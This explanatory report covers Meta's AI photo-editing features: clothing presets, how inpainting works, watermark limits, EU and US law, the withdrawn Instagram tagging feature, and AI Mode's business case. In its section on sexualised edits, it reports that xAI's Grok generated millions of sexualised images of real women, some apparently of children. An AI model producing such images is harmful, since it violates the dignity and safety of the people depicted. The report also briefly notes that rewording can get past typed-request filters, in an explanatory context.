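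Much of this problem comes from processing the photos on Meta's servers instead of on the phone. Apple's Photos app groups pictures by person and assembles "memories" on the phone. If Facebook did the same, it could still offer Marta a collage of the beach, and the pictures of her nephew would reach Meta only if she posted them.

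## Wear It and Wardrobe: changing clothes, hair and accessories

With Facebook's clothing presets, the user picks the photo and asks for the change, so the software doesn't search the camera roll for material. The difficulty is that the edited picture can pass for an ordinary photo and may show someone other than the user.

### Two routes to the presets

Meta didn't say whether the Wear It menu in Stories and the Wardrobe menu for profile pictures have the same items. Both names suggest clothes, and Meta didn't say where the hairstyles are. The only preset it described was the team jersey.

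A Wear It edit normally lasts only as long as the story, but a Wardrobe edit appears beside everything the user writes on Facebook until they change their profile picture.

Facebook already had AI tools for profile pictures and Stories. Meta's *Animate Your Facebook Profile Picture With Meta AI* (2026) announced animations that make the person in a profile picture wave, wear a party hat or stand in falling confetti. It also announced Restyle, which changes the look of a picture in Stories or Memories, for example by turning it into anime or giving it a beach backdrop. MacRumors' *Facebook Adding AI Profile Picture Animations and Story Editing Tools* (2026) dates the launch to 10 February and notes that people apparently couldn't create their own animations. But in Restyle they could type any change they wanted.

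The June presets change one part of a picture and leave the rest looking real, so a friend may well believe that a jersey added this way exists. Anime portraits carry less of this risk because they are obviously not photographs.

### How the software changes a shirt

Suppose Marta wants to swap the grey T-shirt in one of her 2,000 photos for a Brazil jersey. Meta hasn't explained how its presets work, but image editors generally work in a similar way.

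Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) describes the presets in the Meta AI assistant as "suggested prompts". Tapping the jersey on Facebook therefore probably sends the model Marta's photo and an instruction that Meta wrote in advance.

Next, the software finds the region to change. One common method uses a model that labels every pixel as shirt, skin, hair or background. The result is a mask, which is 1 where the picture should change, 0 where it should stay the same, and somewhere in between along the edges.

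The software then fills the region with new pixels. Many image generators do this with diffusion. In training, a computer adds random noise to millions of pictures, and the model learns to predict the noise so that it can be subtracted. To draw a jersey, the model starts with noise where the T-shirt was and removes a little at a time. It takes the rest of the photo into account at every step, so the new fabric matches the lighting and follows the angle of Marta's shoulders.

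To make the model follow the instruction, the software usually asks it for two predictions at each step, one with the instruction and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

prediction used = without + strength × (with − without)

If the predictions for one pixel are 0.2 without the instruction and 0.3 with it, a strength of 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7. Marta may get another grey T-shirt if the strength is too low, while too high a strength tends to produce garish colours and fabric that doesn't suit the scene.

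Finally, the software blends the old and new pictures, using the mask value *m* for each pixel:

final pixel = *m* × new + (1 − *m*) × old

Marta's face has a mask value *m* of 0, so it stays unchanged. At the collar, where *m* might be 0.5, the old brightness of 180 and the new brightness of 60 average to 120, which softens the join.

Many newer editors redraw the whole picture from the photo and the instruction, without a mask. They handle shadows and hair falling over a collar better, but they also redraw the face. The face stays recognisable only because the editors were trained on pairs of pictures that were identical except for the requested change.

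Meta promises in *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) that its newest image model changes "exactly what the user asks for". On 5 July, the model ranked second for editing single images on Arena, a site where people vote for the output they prefer from different models. The ranking is good evidence that people like the model's pictures, but weaker evidence that it keeps faces unchanged, because a voter who has never met the woman in a photo can't tell that her nose has become slightly narrower.

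### Where edits go wrong

Hands are difficult because fingers are small, bend in many ways and often cover part of the clothing. If a person's arms are crossed, the software must redraw the shirt around their fingers without adding extra ones. For the February animations, Meta recommended photos of one person facing the camera and not holding anything. It gave no such advice for the clothing presets, but a photo like that probably works best for them too.

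Lettering goes wrong because image models draw letters as shapes, so the result can look like a word without spelling one. Recent models are much better at lettering. Muse Image can also check its own drafts. In one of Meta's demonstrations, it added a division slash that was missing from a formula on a magazine page. A quick preset on a phone may get less computing time for these checks.

A generated logo has to match the real design, not just look plausible. Brazil's jersey, for example, has five stars above the crest, and a football fan will notice if Marta's has four. Muse Image can search the web for reference pictures, which should help it get crests right.

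Errors in body shape are harder to notice. If Marta is wearing a thick coat, the photo shows little of her shape, so the model generates one based on the bodies in its training pictures. It may make her thinner or change her bust. Hair presets have the same problem when someone is wearing a hat.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of Wear It or Wardrobe, so it isn't known how often any of this happens.

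### Which image model runs the presets

Muse Image almost certainly did not run the presets when they launched in June. Meta released it on 7 July and said that day that it was "coming soon" to Facebook. It was already available in the Meta AI app and website, in Instagram Stories in the United States, and on WhatsApp in some countries.

Meta has not named the earlier system. It could have been one of Meta's older image models, or technology from Midjourney or Black Forest Labs, two image-generation companies whose models Meta used in 2025 for Vibes, its feed of AI videos.

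Muse Image may since have replaced that system. Meta now offers the model to other companies on a page for software developers, so it is no longer confined to a few apps. But Meta does not appear to have announced that the model is on Facebook, or linked it to Wear It or Wardrobe. Meta's statements about Muse Image's quality, watermark and safeguards may therefore not apply to the Facebook presets.

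### How a viewer can tell

Facebook can add an "AI info" label to a post. In September 2024, Meta moved this label into the post's menu for pictures that people had only edited with AI, but kept it on the post itself for pictures that AI had generated entirely. Adding a jersey to a real photo seems to be an edit, so viewers might have to open the menu to learn that AI was used. Meta did not mention labels in its June announcement.

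A picture file can also carry metadata, which is text stored alongside the image. An industry standard called C2PA uses metadata to record how a picture was made or edited. Ordinary reformatting or transmission can strip or corrupt this record, according to *A Content-dependent Watermark for Safeguarding Image Attribution* (2025). A screenshot also loses the record because the phone creates a new file.

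Software adds an invisible watermark to an image by slightly changing many of its pixels, in a pattern that a detector can recognise but people can't see. Meta's version for Muse Image is called Content Seal, and Meta has said it stays intact after cropping, compression, resizing and screenshots.

Reuters tested that claim in July, in a report carried by GDN Online. Meta's detector recognised all 40 original Muse Image pictures, but missed 22 of them (55%) after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. With so few pictures, the true failure rate for crops like these could be from about 40% to 69%. Meta replied that the detector was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

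Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who had not examined Meta's tool, called this a general weakness of the method. He said that resizing, heavy compression and editing can also weaken a watermark, according to the University at Buffalo's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own* (2026).

| Mark | How people find it | After a screenshot | After a heavy crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI info" label | On the post or in its menu | Usually lost, because it belongs to the post | Lost if someone reposts the picture elsewhere |
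| Metadata | With software that reads the file | Lost | Depends on the editing app |
| Content Seal | With Meta's detector | Survives, according to Meta | Missed in 22 of 40 pictures |

Cropping a 3:4 phone photo to a square profile picture removes only a quarter of it, so Content Seal would be more likely to work there than in Reuters' test. Cropping to just the face and shoulders removes much more.

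It isn't clear whether Facebook's presets use Content Seal. Meta's description of it covers pictures that Muse Image makes in the Meta AI app and website. Meta has said since 2024 that it puts invisible watermarks and metadata in realistic images made with Meta AI, so the presets probably leave some mark, but few viewers would check for it. Even if the detector finds nothing, the picture could have been made with another company's software.

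Meta called visible marks potentially distracting in *Video Invisible Watermarking at Scale* (2025). People who want to look as though they own the jersey would probably dislike them too.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark the output of generative AI systems so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. Systems launched before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Those launched later had to comply immediately, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. If Meta offers the presets in the EU, which it hasn't confirmed, their grace period has just ended. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

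This duty is to include a machine-readable mark, which people may never see. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reported that AI-made and AI-altered content now has to carry a label, which could suggest that every edited picture needs a visible one. A separate rule, which took effect on 2 August, requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose this to viewers. Deepfakes are realistic pictures that could falsely appear authentic.

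The Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A football club that uses AI to dress a real celebrity in its new jersey would probably have to tell viewers that it used AI, but Marta would not. The EU has also published optional icons for labelling AI content.

The marking rule also doesn't cover every edit. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes an exception for systems that perform "an assistive function for standard editing" or don't substantially alter the material. Brightening a dark photo would qualify, but swapping someone's clothes probably would not, since it changes what the picture shows.

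The mark must be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking cost into account, so a watermark that heavy cropping destroys might still comply. According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, pictures published before the rules applied can stay unlabelled, so a Wardrobe picture published in June needs no new label.

### From clothing edits to sexualised ones

Replacing a coat with a jersey is technically similar to removing the coat altogether, because in both cases the model finds the clothing and generates something in its place. The body in a sexualised edit is therefore generated too, but that does little to ease the distress of the person whose face is shown.

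Misuse of AI tools that change clothes in photos can spread quickly. In the weeks around New Year 2026, X users replied to photos that women had posted and asked Grok, xAI's assistant, to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

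Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general began investigating xAI two days later. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. X first limited Grok's image tools to paying users, then said it would stop Grok's account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

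Meta's announcement of Wear It and Wardrobe, five months later, contains no rules about sexualised edits. The closest statement came in July, when Meta said that its image tool, Muse Image, had protections against "violent, sexual, or defamatory imagery of real people", according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). A spokesperson also said that people could report content that broke the rules, according to eWeek's *Meta’s Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent*.

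Companies usually combine several such protections. Software can reject an instruction, refuse a photo that seems to show a child, or check the finished picture before the user sees it. Meta has not said which of these it uses for the presets or how often they fail.

Reporting an image has not always led Meta to remove it. In 2024, the Oversight Board ruled on an AI-made nude picture of an Indian public figure on Instagram. A user had reported the picture, but Meta automatically closed the report because nobody had reviewed it within 48 hours. Meta removed the picture only after the board took up the case.

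### The legal limits

American law now gives Meta the same 48 hours to remove such a picture. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, less than a month before Wear It launched, it has also required platforms to meet the 48-hour deadline after a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

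This duty begins only after someone has published the picture and the victim has found it, and it doesn't require the makers of image tools to prevent anything.

The EU has gone further by regulating the tools. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

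Wear It is plainly not meant for this, but the ban also covers a general-purpose tool if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification and the tool lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must also correct misuse that people report. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards.

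The European Commission also sent Meta questions on the day the ban took effect. The questions, described in the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, were about how other companies' "nudification" apps spread through Meta's services, not about Meta's own presets. In 2025, Meta sued the maker of one group of such apps for repeatedly advertising them on Facebook and Instagram.

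Much of the Grok scandal falls into a gap in both the American and the European law. A picture of a colleague in an ordinary bikini can be humiliating, but it shows neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. The American law defines an intimate image by nudity or sexual conduct, so it probably doesn't cover the bikini picture. The European ban doesn't seem to either, although the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 and could still clarify this. A company's own rules therefore matter more for such pictures.

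### How far a menu limits harm

A fixed menu is a safeguard because Meta writes the instructions. Grok's users could type any request, and a filter that blocks one wording may let through another with the same meaning. If Meta offered 30 outfits and tested each on 1,000 varied photos, it would have a manageable 30,000 results to inspect. It could then remove any outfit that produced revealing pictures, or leave swimwear and underwear off the menu. Meta hasn't published the full list of presets, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

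The menu limits which edits users can make, but not which photos they can edit. Meta's announcement doesn't mention any check that the person in the photo is the user, is an adult, or has agreed to the edit. Marta could put a rival team's jersey on her brother-in-law as a joke. Someone else could use a hair preset on a photo of a Muslim colleague who wears a headscarf, and the model might replace the scarf with invented hair. Neither law would treat that as an intimate image, but the colleague might well feel exposed.

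Someone who can't find a degrading outfit in the Wear It menu can try describing one in another Meta tool. Since February, people making a Facebook story have been able to type their own instructions in Restyle, and Meta AI accepts typed instructions elsewhere. Blocking such requests depends on Meta's filters for typed instructions and finished pictures, and Meta has not published test results for those filters.

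The menu probably prevents casual abuse more than determined abuse. Some people would tap "bikini" on a classmate's photo if Facebook offered it, but would not bother to look for another tool that did. A determined abuser would look for one.

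## Muse Image: the Instagram feature withdrawn after three days

On Tuesday 7 July 2026, three weeks after launching Wear It, Meta released its Muse Image model along with a much freer way for people to make pictures of each other. Users of the Meta AI app could name a public Instagram account and make AI images from its photos. Meta removed this feature on Friday 10 July but kept the model available.

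### How tagging worked

Users typed a request and tagged an account by putting an @ sign before its name. For example, they could ask for a birthday card showing the account's owner in a hot-air balloon. Meta has since deleted the passage of its announcement that introduced the feature, but MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026) quotes it. In that passage, Meta suggested uses such as event invitations and personalised graphics. In a separate text for Instagram users, Meta presented tagging as a way for friends to make group trip memes and "playful edits". But users could tag any adult's public account, as Axios reported, so they didn't have to know the person.

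Meta hasn't explained how the feature chose among an account's photos. Meta says Muse Image can combine several reference pictures in one request, including pictures of people, clothing and places. Tagging an account therefore probably fetched some of its photos and added them to the request as references. That is closer to AI Mode's retrieval than to training. *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm CMS, confused the two by describing the controversy as partly about training on public posts, which removing the tagging feature did not stop.

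*The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026), a podcast from the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, described how a CNET reporter testing the feature put a colleague's face on a pirate in under a minute. The colleague did not know until someone told her.

### Who was included and how they could refuse

Meta included adults' public Instagram accounts by default. It left out private accounts and those of people under 18, a spokesperson told The New York Times, according to FOX 5 NY's *Meta Muse Image allows public Instagram photos to be used* (2026). Some reports confusingly called this opt-out feature an "automatic opt-in".

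People who wanted to opt out but keep their accounts public had to open Instagram's settings, find "Sharing and reuse", and turn off one switch for posts and another for reels. The directions in Engadget's *Here's how to block Meta from using your Instagram pictures* took five taps. The setting was available only on mobile. People could already tag accounts while Meta was still rolling it out, so MacRumors warned that some users might not see it yet. Until it appeared, those users could protect themselves only by making their whole account private.

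The switches also covered more than AI. According to the label MacRumors quoted, they controlled reuse "on Instagram and with AI features at Meta". Instagram already let people remix each other's reels by combining them with new footage. Someone who wanted strangers to remix their reels apparently couldn't refuse AI images without also refusing remixes.

*Instagram re-use feature*, a guide from the Nigerian fact-checking organisation Dubawa, shows that Instagram gave people more protection against unwanted remixes than against AI images. Instagram notified people when another public account remixed their content, but not when someone used it to make an AI image. They could remove existing remixes by making their account private or deleting the original reel. Turning reuse off prevented new AI images but did not delete existing ones, and the account's owner had no way of learning whether any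 existed.

The switches also applied only to whole accounts, so people couldn't use them to exclude photos of themselves on someone else's account. Suppose Marta's public Instagram account included beach photos of her sister Ana's son. Ana could make her own account private, but only Marta could opt Marta's account out. The exclusion of under-18s wouldn't have protected the boy either, because it covered only children's own accounts. Sarah Whittle, a social media expert quoted in SAN's *Meta suddenly retracts new 'gross' AI feature*, asked about this case and about people who had never agreed to appear on a public profile. Meta hasn't said whether the feature tried to distinguish an account's owner from other people in the pictures.

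### The objections and Meta's defence

*CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections* (Ray, 2026) reports that Creative Artists Agency (CAA), a Hollywood talent agency, objected to the feature on Wednesday 8 July. CAA said that nobody should use a person's likeness, voice or creative work without "clear, documented consent", and asked Meta to make the feature opt-in. It also wanted artists to be able to set restrictions, monitor how people used their likeness, and prevent fake endorsements. Making the feature opt-in would not have been enough to meet those demands, because people can't monitor images they aren't told about.

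On Thursday SAG-AFTRA, the union for American actors and other media professionals, told its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. It called anything less than a "clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable, according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey's Reuters article *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. The actor Hannah Einbinder also urged people to turn the setting off.

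The campaign group Privacy International made a broader criticism, telling the BBC that the tool was the latest sign that AI companies treat people's images and data as "raw material to be exploited", according to Tubefilter's *Meta's latest feature uses Instagram content for AI fodder* (2026). A better-designed switch would not resolve that complaint, whereas CAA and SAG-AFTRA could have accepted an opt-in feature.

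In *Meta AI Image Generation Feature Is an Egregious Invasion of User Privacy*, the American consumer group Public Citizen asked Congress to require consent before companies use a person's likeness in AI products. The independent Australian MP Allegra Spender said she was "really worried" and opted out, according to AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026).

Meta defended the feature, saying it had built in "strong controls and safety guardrails from day one". Its spokesperson cited the excluded accounts and said adults could opt out "with just a couple clicks", Tubefilter reported.

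An adult who knew about the controls could use them to stop new images. The number of taps was a smaller problem than the need to hear about the feature first, because it had launched only that week, possibly in an app the person didn't use. Meta's protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images also allowed other pictures that the person shown would hate, such as an invented night out with an ex-husband.

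### The withdrawal

Shortly before the withdrawal, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, told Axios that the company was getting a lot of feedback and "being thoughtful" about what to do next. Meta added a note to the launch announcement at 3:45 p.m. California time on 10 July, about 77 hours after publishing it. The company said it had meant to offer a useful creative tool and give people control over whether others could reference their public content. It said it had heard that the feature "missed the mark", so the feature was "no longer available".

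Meta didn't say in the note what would happen to the images people had already made. PPC Land pointed out that it also didn't say how many there were or how many accounts people had tagged. There is no public sign that Meta deleted the images. Users could also download them, and Meta can't delete those copies. Its invisible watermark might show that a copy was made with AI, but not whether the person in it had agreed.

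Muse Image continued to make pictures in the Meta AI app and on WhatsApp, and to power more than 30 effects in Instagram Stories, after Meta withdrew the Instagram feature. Some reports made the withdrawal sound larger than it was, including one in AdNews that said Meta had pulled Muse Image.

Users can also still upload photos from their phones and ask Muse Image to put the people in them into a new scene. A stranger could save a picture from Ana's public Instagram account, upload it, and perhaps get much the same result as tagging her would have produced. Meta's filters might block the request, but the company hasn't described a check that the person in an uploaded photo has agreed. Removing the tagging feature probably didn't make such pictures impossible, but it made misuse slower and meant that Meta no longer fetched the photos itself.

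### What has happened since

No regulator appears to have announced an investigation of the tagging feature. Engadget's reporter found the reuse setting switched on in France and expected Meta to run into trouble with European privacy law, but Meta withdrew the feature before any authority acted publicly. The OECD's database of AI incidents lists the case as *Meta Withdraws AI Tool Over Instagram Photo Privacy Backlash*, but that entry is AI-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official view.

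On 4 September 2026, residents of Illinois and California filed a proposed class action against Meta in a federal court in Chicago, mainly over uses of people's photos other than the withdrawn feature. Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), the plaintiffs' law firm, alleges that Meta trained Muse Image and an older image model, Emu, on Facebook and Instagram photos and stored biometric information about the people in them without the consent that Illinois law requires. The suit also concerns NameTag, a face-recognition system for Meta's smart glasses.

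According to the firm's press release, which doesn't mention tagging, the plaintiffs allege that Meta's models can also extract and store biometric information from faces in the images people submit with a prompt. If tagging worked by adding an account's photos to the prompt, as seems likely, lawyers could try to extend this argument to people whose accounts strangers tagged in July.

Meta previewed Muse Video alongside Muse Image, and in July said it was "coming soon" to creators and to Meta AI. Meta doesn't appear to have said whether people will be able to make videos from someone else's account, which could bring tagging back in another form. Tubefilter suggested that Meta make Muse Video opt-in from the start.

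A video feature that Meta announced in November avoids the problem by using the user's own Muse avatar. People can turn their avatar into a dancing video and post it to their Instagram Stories, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now*. It isn't clear whether the Muse Video model generates these clips.

### Tagging and AI Mode compared

At a stranger's request, both features gave an AI system public content that people had posted for another purpose. Neither came with a promise to tell the people concerned.

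| | Instagram tagging | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Content reused | Photos from a public account that the user names | Public posts, comments, Reels and Group discussions that the system selects |
| Whether people can recognise the person | Usually, since the picture is meant to show them | Sometimes, from a name, a link to the post or personal details |
| What a stranger can make | A new picture of the person in a scene that never happened | A written answer that may repeat, distort or combine what the person posted |
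| Whether the person can refuse | Yes, with two switches or a private account, but earlier images remain | No opt-out announced; people can delete posts or, in some cases, restrict their audience |

The last row is surprising because Meta withdrew the feature that people could opt out of and kept AI Mode, which has no opt-out. Turning off Instagram's reuse setting probably doesn't stop AI Mode from citing a public reel. The setting's label mentions "AI features at Meta", but it is about letting people "create with" someone's content. Meta hasn't said whether the setting also covers AI Mode.

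It also isn't clear that AI Mode can do less harm than Muse Image. A picture of Ana as a pirate might embarrass her, but an answer that combined her address with her holiday dates could help a burglar. No published test shows whether AI Mode would give such an answer.

### Why Meta withdrew only one of them

The only reason Meta has given for the withdrawal is feedback, and it hasn't publicly compared the two features, so any fuller explanation is an inference.

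The default setting, which most critics blamed, explains much of the anger but not the different outcomes, since AI Mode has no announced opt-out. Such defaults are also common. Eight of the ten social platforms in a study by the security company Surfshark include users in AI training by default, according to PPC Land. Meta has trained models on Americans' public posts for years without offering them a way to object, and it has continued despite criticism.

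Recognisable faces are a better explanation. Anyone can understand a fake picture of themselves without knowing what retrieval is, and a journalist can demonstrate the problem with one screenshot. A parent whose comment about a beach contributed half a sentence to an AI Mode answer will probably never see that answer. But faces can't be the whole explanation, because camera roll suggestions process the faces of people who never agreed, and Meta expanded that feature to Europe after similar criticism. Wear It also doesn't appear to stop people from editing a photo of someone else.

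In both of those cases, however, the user already has the photo. With tagging, a stranger supplied only a name, and Meta found the face. This made it much harder for Meta to blame the user for any misuse. This difference also fits what Meta kept, since people can still upload a photo of another person to Muse Image.

Organised opposition probably sped up the withdrawal. Actors earn their living from their faces and have a union and agents to defend them, unlike people who answer questions in parents' Groups, whom nobody represents. CAA said it had raised its concerns with Meta directly, and Meta withdrew the feature one day after SAG-AFTRA's call to opt out. But ordinary users, campaigners and a politician complained in the same few days, so the timing doesn't show whose objection mattered most.

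Legal risk may also have contributed. California's right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness. In 2023, a federal judge there refused to dismiss a claim under that law by Kyland Young, a former reality television contestant, against the maker of the face-swapping app Reface, according to Knowing Machines. In February 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), Meta's lead regulator in the EU, opened an inquiry into X over sexualised images of real people made with Grok. Meta's lawyers presumably knew all this before 7 July, so the law alone doesn't explain why Meta changed its mind within three days. The backlash may have made a lawsuit look more likely.

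Meta also had little to lose by removing tagging, since Muse Image works without it. AI Mode, by contrast, would be an ordinary chatbot in a search tab without other people's posts. The most likely explanation for the withdrawal is that people objected quickly to Meta fetching a recognisable face for a stranger, and that Meta could easily give up the feature. If so, a published screenshot of AI Mode profiling a named private person could provoke a similar backlash.

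## What Meta gains and what creators may lose

Meta doesn't charge for AI Mode, and writing an answer takes more computing than showing a list of results. Meta therefore has to recover the cost indirectly, most likely through advertising. Meta (2026) reported that advertising made up $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion in revenue for April to June 2026.

### More time in the app

Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told investors in July that revenue depends on how engaging the apps are and how well the company turns that engagement into money. In the second quarter, Meta showed 14% more ads than a year earlier and charged 12% more for the average ad. Together those increases come to about 28%, close to the 27% growth in advertising revenue.

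AI Mode could increase the number of ads Meta shows by keeping people on Facebook who would otherwise have searched on Google. Someone who asks Facebook about summer escapes and then watches a few Reels about Whidbey Island may see Meta's ads instead of Google's. If AI Mode had raised the number of ads by 0.1% that quarter, at the same average price, it would have brought in about $59 million.

It could also have the opposite effect. Meta sells ads in ordinary Facebook search results, so a person who reads one answer and closes the app may see fewer ads than someone who scrolls through a list. Meta hasn't published evidence either way, or shown that AI Mode takes any searches from Google. When an analyst said on the July call that many people use AI as a "glorified search tool", Zuckerberg talked mostly about personal agents.

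### Ads and ad targeting

Meta does not appear to have announced ads inside AI Mode's answers. On the July call, Li named Threads and WhatsApp, but not AI Mode, as newer places for ads. Meta could still add ads to AI Mode, as Google has done with its AI Overviews.

Meta could also take commissions through AI Mode, though it hasn't announced any. It plans to charge sellers a commission on purchases that Muse, its personal agent, helps to make, according to a Chinese translation of the October earnings call in Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). More than a quarter of Muse's users use it for something related to shopping, and the average order is over $200. If Meta took commissions through AI Mode too, someone asking for a good campsite would have reason to wonder whether the recommended one had paid Meta.

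An AI Mode question can be valuable to Meta even without ads, because it reveals what someone is about to do. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads it shows them. When Meta announced the change in October 2025, it gave the example of a person who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. People can adjust their ad preferences, but Meta offered no way to opt out of this use entirely. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

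Meta probably treats questions typed into AI Mode as conversations it can use to target ads, because Meta AI answers them, though Meta hasn't confirmed this. A search for summer escapes could then lead to hotel ads. Meta said it would not target ads using conversations about certain sensitive subjects, including health, religion and politics. If a parent asks for a beach suitable for a child recovering from surgery, Meta would have to use the travel details without the health details.

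### Subscriptions

Meta also began selling new subscriptions in 2026. The Next Web gave these American prices in June:

| Subscription | Price per month | What it includes | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Plus | $3.99 | Premium features on Facebook | Launched 27 May |
| Instagram Plus | $3.99 | Premium features on Instagram | Launched 27 May |
| Meta One Plus | $7.99 | More advanced AI models and higher usage limits | Planned for later in 2026 |
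| Meta One Premium | $19.99 | More advanced AI models and higher usage limits | Planned for later in 2026 |

Zuckerberg said in July that Meta One had just launched and that Meta would offer various tiers as demand grew, but he gave no prices. The final prices may therefore differ from those in June.

The Next Web also wrote that Facebook Plus and Instagram Plus remove ads, which is doubtful. A subscription at $3.99 a month brings in about $48 a year, while Zuckerberg said in October that the average American user of Meta's apps is worth hundreds of dollars a year. Meta has sold ad-free subscriptions in Britain from £2.99 a month since 2025, so the price alone doesn't rule it out. But Meta introduced those after pressure from the data protection regulator, which it doesn't face in the United States.

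None of these descriptions mentions AI Mode. Subscriptions are also a small business so far. In the third quarter, Meta's apps earned $1.1 billion from everything other than advertising, including the fees businesses pay to send WhatsApp messages. That was up 59% from a year earlier but still less than 2% of the company's revenue.

### What the usage figures measure

Meta does not appear to have published a usage figure for AI Mode alone. Zuckerberg and Li didn't mention AI Mode in their prepared remarks in July, although Zuckerberg mentioned Forum, the much smaller Groups app.

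The 60% rise in daily users of Meta AI across all its apps is the figure most likely to be mistaken for a measure of AI Mode's use. Zuckerberg was counting from the April rebuild around Muse Spark, so about ten weeks of the growth probably came before AI Mode launched, and AI Mode had been out for only six weeks. Someone who already chatted with Meta AI every day and then tried AI Mode would not have raised the count.

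According to TheFly's *Meta says capital expenditures dollar growth will be notably larger in FY26*, Meta said in October 2025 that Meta AI had more than a billion monthly users. The 60% increase can't be applied to that total, because a person who asks one question a month counts in the monthly total but on only one day in the daily figures.

The October 2026 call added three impressive numbers, none of which measures AI Mode:

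- The average time each person spends with Meta AI had doubled since April. This covers the assistant in every app, and more time doesn't necessarily mean better answers.
- Activity on Facebook and Instagram had reached record levels, which Zuckerberg credited to the rapid growth of video.
- More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, as Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, also reported. About a quarter of them use that agent on any given day, or roughly 2.5 million people.

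### Credit, pay and statistics

Johnson's test showed that AI Mode's answers link to at least some of the posts they draw on. The Next Web complained that authors get no "clear attribution". Both accounts may be right, since a small link under an answer helps a creator much less than a sentence that names them. Meta promised in April to credit creators but didn't say how.

Meta has not announced any payment for posts that AI Mode uses. Facebook pays some creators through its Content Monetization programme, based on how well their public videos, photos and text posts perform. If an AI Mode answer lists the three best beaches from a creator's Reel and the reader never opens the Reel, the creator presumably earns nothing from that reader.

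Some news publishers have a better deal. In December 2025, Meta signed agreements with companies including CNN, Fox News, USA Today and Le Monde to use their articles in Meta AI's answers, with links to their sites. It isn't clear whether those agreements cover AI Mode. They show that Meta will pay for material when the owner can withhold it, but a parent in a public Group can withhold material only by not posting it.

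Meta hasn't announced any statistics that would show people how often AI Mode uses their posts. Creators can see how many views a Reel gets, but a drop could come from AI Mode, a change to the feed or a dull Reel. To estimate how many views they lose to AI Mode, they would need to know how many people read an answer based on their post without opening the post, and only Meta could count that.

### Clicks after Google's AI summaries

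The best-known evidence on whether people open the sources concerns Google search. In *Google users are less likely to click on links…* (2025), Chapekis and Lieb of the Pew Research Center studied 68,879 Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 American adults who had agreed to share their browsing. The researchers repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced an AI summary, and 18% did.

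| What people did | Searches with an AI summary | Searches without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | Not applicable |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Users clicked a result in 150 of every 1,000 searches without a summary. With a summary, they clicked a result or a link in the summary in at most 90 of every 1,000 searches, a drop of at least 40%.

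The summaries may not have caused the whole drop. Google showed them more often for long searches and for questions, and someone who only wants to know how long to boil an egg might not click on anything even without a summary. Google called the study's method flawed and its searches unrepresentative. Some participants may also have seen a different page from the one the researchers got in April.

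Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, tried to address the first problem by comparing click rates for the same kinds of search before and after the summaries arrived. Using 300,000 search phrases, it estimated in April 2025 that an AI Overview cut clicks on the top result by 34.5%. It raised the estimate to 58% in February 2026. Ahrefs has an interest in the subject because its customers worry about search traffic, but its results are consistent with Pew's.

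Most searches that end without a click do so for reasons other than Google's AI, such as weather forecasts and sports scores that Google shows on the results page. The Next Web wrote in its article on AI Mode that about 60% of searches now end without a click, and linked this to Google's AI. But the research firm SparkToro had already found a rate of 58.5% in the United States in 2024, using data from before AI Overviews were widely available.

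### What carries over to Facebook

Pew found that people who already have an answer seldom open the source, and this probably applies to AI Mode too. The effect could be even stronger on Facebook, because users there choose the AI Mode tab, while Google puts summaries above ordinary results whether or not people want them. But people can still use Facebook's older search options, so the loss would be limited to searches that move to the new tab.

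A click on a Google result, however, usually takes the reader to another company's website, where that company can show ads or sell something. A tap on a Reel keeps the viewer inside Facebook, where Meta can show ads. Meta misses that chance when nobody opens the source, so it has a reason to make the links attractive that Google largely lacks.

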